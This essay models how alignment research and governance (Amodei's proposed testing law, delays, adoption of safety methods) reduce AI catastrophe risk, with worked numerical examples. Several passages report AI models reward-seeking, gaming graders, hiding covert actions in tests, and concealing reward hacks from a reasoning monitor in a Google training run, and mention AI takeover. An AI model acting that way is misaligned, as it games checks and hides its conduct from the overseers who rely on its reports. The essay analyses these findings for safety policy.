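Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. People who work on AI governance try to influence who builds powerful systems and under what conditions, through laws, international agreements and companies' own rules.

AI industry leaders differ about how much of the risk such work could remove. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the right choices could make the risks very small. In Jones's spending model, that would mean the removable share is close to 100%. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI warn in a memo published the same day that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding (quoted in VandeHei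 and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026). If they are right, alignment research alone can remove only part of the risk.

### Three kinds of alignment work

Some research solves only one part of a problem, and developers must solve every part to reduce the risk. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at OpenAI and the testing company Apollo Research, concerns models that produce the right outputs for the wrong reasons. In an older example, an AI agent learned to run to the right through a game level instead of collecting the coin that its designers rewarded. A more capable model, which the paper calls a reward-seeker, may learn to try to satisfy its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, regardless of what its designers wanted. Measuring reward-seeking does not itself change a model, so it lowers the risk only if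 developers can also correct what they find and both steps still work on much stronger systems.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity has an independent 50% chance of solving each of those three problems in time, and that AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe unless all three are solved. The risk is then 17.5%. Solving one problem for certain lowers it to 15%, solving a second lowers it to 10%, and solving the third removes it, so the same kind of achievement removes 2.5, 5 and then 10 percentage points. Someone who expects two of the problems to remain unsolved should therefore expect almost no benefit from solving the other one. For the same reason, the pessimist in Christiano's example should change their estimate by less than one percentage point if their pessimism comes mainly from the other problems.

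Other research lowers the rate at which models misbehave. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some outputs over others, can make a trait such as deceptiveness more or less common in the model's behaviour. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures cause these changes. If developers knew which pressure made a harmful trait more common, they could change the training to reduce it. A change that prevents a quarter of the failures caused by the trait would remove about a quarter of the risk from them, whether that risk is 2% or 20%, provided the failures it prevents are as dangerous as the rest.

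Fixing one specific fault is more like asteroid deflection, in that it removes a roughly fixed amount of the total risk. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes such a fault. In a small training run, rewards and penalties also acted on the model's written reasoning, and the model increasingly took shortcuts without mentioning them. Withholding the reasoning from the grader removes that cause of concealment, but it does not reduce the risk from models that conceal things for other reasons or from people who misuse AI.

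### From test results to the risk of catastrophe

Most of the numbers in alignment research are rates of misbehaviour, because only the rate is easy to measure. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. As the title suggests, cheating when little is at stake is a reason to worry about cases where more is. Cheating in a test shows that something is wrong with a model, but the absence of cheating is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because the model may have learned only how to pass.

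Suppose a model hides what it is doing from its users in 12% of test runs, and new training lowers this to 0.4%. This thirtyfold fall does not justify dividing the risk of an AI catastrophe by thirty, even for the developer that ran the tests.

The 12% may be a mixture of, say, 11.7 points from careless habits and 0.3 from deliberate deception. If the training cuts the careless part to 0.1 points and leaves the deception alone, the total falls to 0.4%. But careless covert acts may be mostly harmless, and if only the deception could lead to a catastrophe, the risk of one hasn't changed.

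The training may also have changed only how the model behaves when it expects a grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* notes that versions of several frontier models, saved during training, reasoned explicitly about what the grader wanted without any special prompting. (Frontier models are the most capable ones of their time.) Let w be the probability that the improvement in the tests carries over fully to real use, and suppose that otherwise nothing carries over. The expected share of the risk that remains is then

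w/30 + (1 − w).

If w is 90%, about 13% of the risk remains, which is nearly an eightfold fall. If w is 50%, about 52% remains. A test result ten times better, corresponding to a three-hundredfold fall, would lower the remaining risk from 13% to 10% in the first case and from 52% to 50% in the second. So beyond a certain point, better scores on the same tests matter much less than better evidence that the tests are valid.

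As with repeated attempts in general, the reduction in risk also depends on the number of dangerous occasions. Suppose a model takes each opportunity to cause a catastrophe as often as it acts covertly in tests, so that the rate falls from 12% to 0.4%. Over a hundred independent opportunities, the total risk falls from almost 100% to 33%, and over a thousand it is still 98% at the lower rate. If the 12% and 0.4% are instead the probabilities that training has produced a faulty model, and all copies of that model fail together, the risk falls thirtyfold however many opportunities there are.

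Developers may also respond to good results by trusting the model more. If they give it thirty times as many dangerous tasks because it now fails a thirtieth as often, the expected number of failures does not change.

The Google run shows the danger of measuring the wrong thing. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google researchers who went back to a small run, not part of any production model, and looked for reward hacking, which means earning a high score by a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. During training, hacking-related words became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as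 often as before, which is evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions.

If the 26% rise reflects the true number of hacks, the run changed as follows for every 100 hacks at the start.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Hacks the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks it did not mention | 11 | 46 |

Hacking increased after the training, although judging by the model's vocabulary would have suggested that the training removed 61% of it. A monitor that caught every hack the model mentioned, and no others, would have missed roughly four times as many hacks as before. These figures show that the measured share of a problem removed can be positive even when the problem has grown. They don't show how large the error would be elsewhere, because the run was small and shortcuts on training tasks are very different from catastrophes.

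### Amodei's proposal and the objection to it

Governance can reach developers who would never choose to run such tests. In June 2026 Amodei had already called for mandatory testing, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. His November essay outlines a law with five elements, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes:

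- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations that they license, would test the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Evaluators inside each company would have roughly the same access as employees.
- A "speed limit" would prevent AI systems from improving their successors without human involvement. It might take the form of a waiting period before a much more capable model could help to build the next.
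- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

VandeHei and Allen say the suggested waiting period is 60 to 90 days. Amodei thinks stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable.

The main objection is that such a law would protect the companies that asked for it. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. VandeHei and Allen report that safety advocates reply that small models also carry risks, particularly those that anyone can download and alter.

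Dave Karpf had made a different complaint about the first version of the plan. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees that a commercial race makes harm more likely, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race. The November essay partly answers this complaint. It says that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, and it asks for compulsory rules.

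Stanton describes the five elements as concerning frontier models, so a business that adapts a small model might avoid most of the costs Sacks has in mind, though a start-up trying to reach the frontier would not. The loss of safety from exempting small models depends on how much of the risk comes from them.

### How much of the risk a rule covers

If risk is spread evenly among developers, a rule that covers a share k of them and prevents a share f of their failures removes a share k × f of the risk. For example, a rule that covers 80% of developers and prevents half of their failures removes 40% of the risk.

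But risk is probably not spread evenly, in which case k has to be the share of the risk that comes from covered developers. The table shows what a rule that prevents half of their failures would do in four cases, ignoring the small overlap between the risks.

| Situation | Risk from covered developers | Risk from others | Points removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk spread evenly, 80% covered | 8% | 2% | 4 | 40% |
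| Most risk lies outside the rule | 2% | 8% | 1 | 10% |
| AI is twice as dangerous everywhere | 16% | 4% | 8 | 40% |
| Only the others are more dangerous | 8% | 12% | 4 | 20% |

The first and third rows fit removing a fixed share of the risk, and the first and last rows fit removing a fixed amount. So two people who disagree about the total risk from AI need to ask whether they disagree about the technology or about its least careful developers. There is some reason to expect the second row's problem in practice, because a developer that avoids rules, or moves abroad to escape them, may be careless in other ways.

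Amodei writes that a single company's defection is enough to put the public at risk, even if the others operate safely. Whether this makes partial coverage nearly worthless depends on how dangerous each company is. If five frontier developers each have an independent 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 18.5%. Making four of them perfectly safe lowers it to 4%, which removes more than three-quarters of the risk. If each has a 60% chance, the total is 99%, and making four of them safe still leaves 60%. Making just one safe removes only 1.5 percentage points. An extreme pessimist should therefore expect most of the benefit to come from making the last developer safe.

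The share f needs the same scrutiny. In September 2026 the leading laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. Its coverage is wide, but VandeHei and Allen say there has been no real enforcement, so it may prevent few failures beyond those the companies would have prevented anyway.

Outside testing can have a similar weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework that would require the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test models before release. The centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed a deadline. The critique concludes that the requirement would constrain developers only in proportion to the centre's capacity.

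If developers can release models untested, a testing centre with limited capacity can turn a proportional cut in risk into a fixed amount. Suppose the centre can test ten models a year, one model in ten is dangerous, a test catches 60% of dangerous models, and developers hold back any model that fails. If they plan to release ten models a year, testing stops 60% of the dangerous ones. If they plan to release forty and the centre picks ten at random, testing still stops 0.6 dangerous models a year on average, but that is only 15% of them. The centre could do better by choosing the models that look most dangerous. Requiring a licence for every release would keep the share at 60%, but models would have to queue for testing.

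How much risk a rule can remove also depends on the stage at which it applies. Amodei would let the government block training and internal use as well as commercial release. If half the danger arises before release, for instance because a model is already helping to build its successor, a rule that covers only releases can reduce only the other half.

### Limits on training, and delay

In the threshold model, research improves humanity's methods, while a limit on AI capability holds down how good those methods need to be. Altman and Brockman propose shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with laboratories proving their safeguards before they pass the next limit. As long as such a limit holds, it removes the risk from systems above it but does not change the risk from existing systems.

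A 90-day delay only postpones the danger by 90 days unless people use the time to improve the system or their safety methods. In Gan's scenario, a company that devotes all its computing power to safety halves the monthly hazard every 2.9 months, so a 90-day delay would cut it by about half. If the company gave only a tenth of its computing power to safety, and research slowed in proportion, the same delay would cut the hazard by about 7%.

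Delay therefore reduces risk in the same way as the research done during it. In Gan's model, each month of work removes a share of the hazard, so each month of delay does too. If the threshold is instead equally likely to lie anywhere within the next hundred months of work, each month removes one percentage point of risk.

Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before allowing it to do research on improving later models. On Gan's figures, a two-week delay would cut the hazard by about 10% if all computing power went to safety, and by about 1% if a tenth did. The company has also moved the training of its next model from November to January, to give its staff time to improve both the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This second delay can remove both a fixed amount of risk and a share of it. Better security removes a fixed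 amount by closing one route to catastrophe, theft by someone less careful, while better alignment might remove a share by lowering the rate of failure more generally.

Delay may also help governance. Axios quotes Amodei as saying that AI advances at a lightning pace while legislation moves very slowly. Even if extra time did not help research, it might let a legislature finish a law.

### Rules that fail to pass or raise the risk

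A proposed law removes no risk unless it passes. VandeHei and Allen observe that there were no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Stanton quotes two professors on the prospects for legislation once Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the Trump administration to veto whatever Congress passes. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may be willing to cooperate because they have seen the consequences of inaction.

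The value of funding a campaign for a law depends on how much the campaign raises the law's chance of passing. Suppose a law would remove a fifth of a 10% risk, and a campaign would raise its chance of passing from 20% to 30%. The campaign then removes 0.2 percentage points of risk in expectation. If the risk were 1% and the chance of passage rose by as much, the campaign would remove 0.02 points. But the chance of passage may itself depend on the level of risk. Frequent accidents would make a high risk visible and might win votes for the law, whereas a race between companies and countries that made the risk high could also make the law harder to pass.

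Rules can also increase the risk. Suppose a careful developer has an 80% chance of building the first very powerful system, with a 10% risk of catastrophe, and a careless rival would otherwise build it with a 25% risk. The total risk is 13%. Suppose a law then delays the careful developer, and the extra research lowers its risk to 7% but its chance of being first drops to 60%. The total risk rises to 14.2%. The delay reduces the total risk only if the careful developer keeps more than a two-thirds chance of being first.

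If an agreement instead delays both equally, and the rival's risk also falls by three-tenths, the total drops to 9.1%. This is the argument for international agreements, and it explains why a delay that is harmful when only one country adopts it can be useful when both do. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has endorsed the idea. The principle alone does not specify what any developer must stop doing, so its effect would depend on the rules that governments attached to it.

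Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety, but also to preserve the American lead through measures including export controls on chips and limits on remote access to data centres. In the example, those measures would protect the 80%. They might also make it harder to reach an agreement on the joint delay, which carries the smaller risk.

Concentrating power creates a different kind of harm. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, describes two long-term dangers from superintelligent AI: the AI could take over, or an authoritarian country could use it to dominate the world and make its ideology permanent. A law that left very few developers would be easier to enforce and might lower the risk of AI takeover, but it could raise the risk of permanent domination if one of those developers, or the state that controls it, abused its position. Sacks's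 objection concerns competition between companies, but anyone who counts permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe has another reason to take market concentration seriously.

### Safe methods and their adoption

A method for making AI safe helps only where developers use it. Let a be the share of the risk that comes from developers who adopt the method, and f the share of their failures that it prevents. The method then removes a × f of the total risk. Alignment research raises f, and governance can raise a.

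| Adoption | Method prevents 10% of failures | Method prevents 50% | Method prevents 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% removed | 10% removed | 18% removed |
| 80% | 8% removed | 40% removed | 72% removed |

Alignment research and AI governance are each worth more when the other succeeds. If governance raises adoption of an alignment method from 20% to 80%, it removes another 6% of the risk when the method is 10% effective and another 54% when it is 90% effective. If research raises the method's effectiveness from 10% to 90%, it removes another 16% of the risk at 20% adoption and another 64% at 80% adoption.

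In the layered model of pandemic defence, by contrast, strengthening one layer leaves fewer threats for the others to stop, so improving those others prevents fewer catastrophes. This is because a pathogen must get past every layer to cause a catastrophe, whereas a safe method reduces risk only if someone invents it and someone uses it. For safe methods, a given increase in adoption or effectiveness removes more risk when it goes to whichever is lower. If adoption is 20% and the method prevents 80% of failures, raising adoption by ten percentage points removes another 8% of the risk, while raising effectiveness by ten points removes another 2%.

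Safety methods can also spread without a law. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's safety practices, partly to attract staff. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in it. He concedes that this works best for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. The developers most worth persuading may also care least about such recruits, and he wants a legal requirement for those developers.

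Governance depends on alignment research because an evaluator can block a dangerous model only if a test detects the danger. If a reward-seeking model passes every test, the power to stop its release is useless. A rule that laboratories must prove their safeguards before building stronger systems also requires a method of proof. Without one, the rule either stops laboratories from building those systems or lets them proceed on weak evidence.

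Alignment research and governance can also substitute for each other. Suppose a strict limit on training would remove three-quarters of a 20% risk, leaving 5%. An alignment method that halves the remaining risk would then remove 2.5 percentage points, compared with 10 without the limit. Rules that stop dangerous systems from being built therefore reduce the value of alignment research for as long as they hold, but it becomes more valuable when rules require developers to use safe methods.

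### Published estimates

Greaves and MacAskill give one of the clearest estimates of how much spending could reduce AI risk. They put the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe over the coming century at 0.1% or more, and estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would remove at least 1% of that risk. Together, these figures imply a reduction of at least 0.001 percentage points. Greaves and MacAskill treat the effect as a share of the risk, as they also do for asteroids and pandemics, but don't argue for that choice. They acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence for AI safety work.

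Whether spending removes a fixed share of existential risk or a fixed amount matters because Greaves and MacAskill chose a deliberately low baseline risk of 0.1%. They report that expert judgement tends to put the risk at 1–10%. If $1 billion removes 1% of the risk, it removes 0.001 percentage points at their baseline, but 0.1 points if the risk is 10%. Removing 0.01 points would then cost $10 billion at their baseline, ten times the top of the range that the *.01% Fund* proposal set, and $100 million at 10%, the bottom of that range. If $1 billion instead removed a fixed 0.001 points, removing 0.01 points would cost $10 billion whatever the baseline.

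*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* estimates the effect of one more researcher in microdooms, each a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe. In its main model, the field starts with 350 people and has an ideal size of 100,000, at which it would reduce the risk by 20 percentage points. One more career then averts 49 microdooms. Two such careers would remove about 0.01 percentage points of risk, which would make them far cheaper than anything the *.01% Fund* hoped to pay for.

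The model's benefits grow with the logarithm of the workforce, so each doubling of the workforce reduces the risk by the same amount, about 1.2 percentage points. With 2,500 people already in the field, one more career averts only about 7 microdooms (0.0007 percentage points of risk). The 20 points are an input to the model. The author, who calls the models extremely naive, assumes that the risk from AI is above 20%, so someone who puts it at 10% would need to choose a different input.

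*Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* estimates the share of the risk that each person in the field removes. It assumes the field has a 10% chance of averting disaster in cases where AI would otherwise be misaligned and safety work could plausibly matter, then divides that chance by the number of people. A commenter objected that this gives the average effect of a researcher, while a person choosing a career needs to know the effect of adding one more. The commenter pointed out that a field of 500 people would have much more than half the chance of a field of 1,000. If 1,000 people have a 10% chance and 500 have 9%, the average is 0.01% of the risk per person across all 1,000, but only 0.002% across the second 500.

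That objection supports a curve like the one in the microdoom model, and a threshold can explain such a curve. Suppose nobody knows how many researchers it would take to solve the problem, and the number is as likely to lie between 500 and 1,000 as between 1,000 and 2,000, or within any other doubling up to 100,000. Each doubling of the field then adds the same amount to the chance of success.

*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* assumes, in its median case, a 50% chance of a 5% reduction in risk, shared among 2,500 researchers. It multiplies these percentages by about 500 billion years of life at stake and gets 12.5 billion years saved, or 5 million per researcher. Because the calculation includes no baseline risk, the 5% amounts to five percentage points. If the author meant a twentieth of the existing risk, the result is correct only if extinction is otherwise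 certain, and at a 10% baseline it is ten times too high.

*What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026) uses separate inputs for the risk, the tractability of the problem, and the chance that someone else would have done the same work. The natural reading is therefore that the work removes a share of the risk, as in the 80,000 Hours framework. It values an early-career researcher's work as equivalent to donating a few million dollars a year to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. The author later endorsed the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions about AI imply.

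| Estimate | Central assumption | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| *The Case for Strong Longtermism* | $1 billion averts 1% of would-be catastrophes | Share |
| *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* | 100,000 people would remove 20 points | Amount |
| *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* | The field averts 10% of would-be disasters | Share |
| *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* | 50% chance of a 5% reduction, with no baseline | Amount |
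| *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* | Risk and tractability are separate inputs | Share |

In each case the pattern comes from how the author set up the multiplication, not from evidence about how research affects risk. A reader who has a different baseline but copies the final figure may therefore be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, even if they agree with the author about research.

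For policy, the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on biological risk comes closest to an expert forecast. Its experts estimated the risk before and after a package of safeguards, but those estimates don't show whether the safeguards remove a fixed amount of risk or a fixed share. The survey also did not cover AI systems that escape human control. A similar survey about Amodei's law would be more useful if the same experts gave estimates at two baselines, one where AI is more dangerous in every company and one where it is more dangerous only in companies the law doesn't cover.
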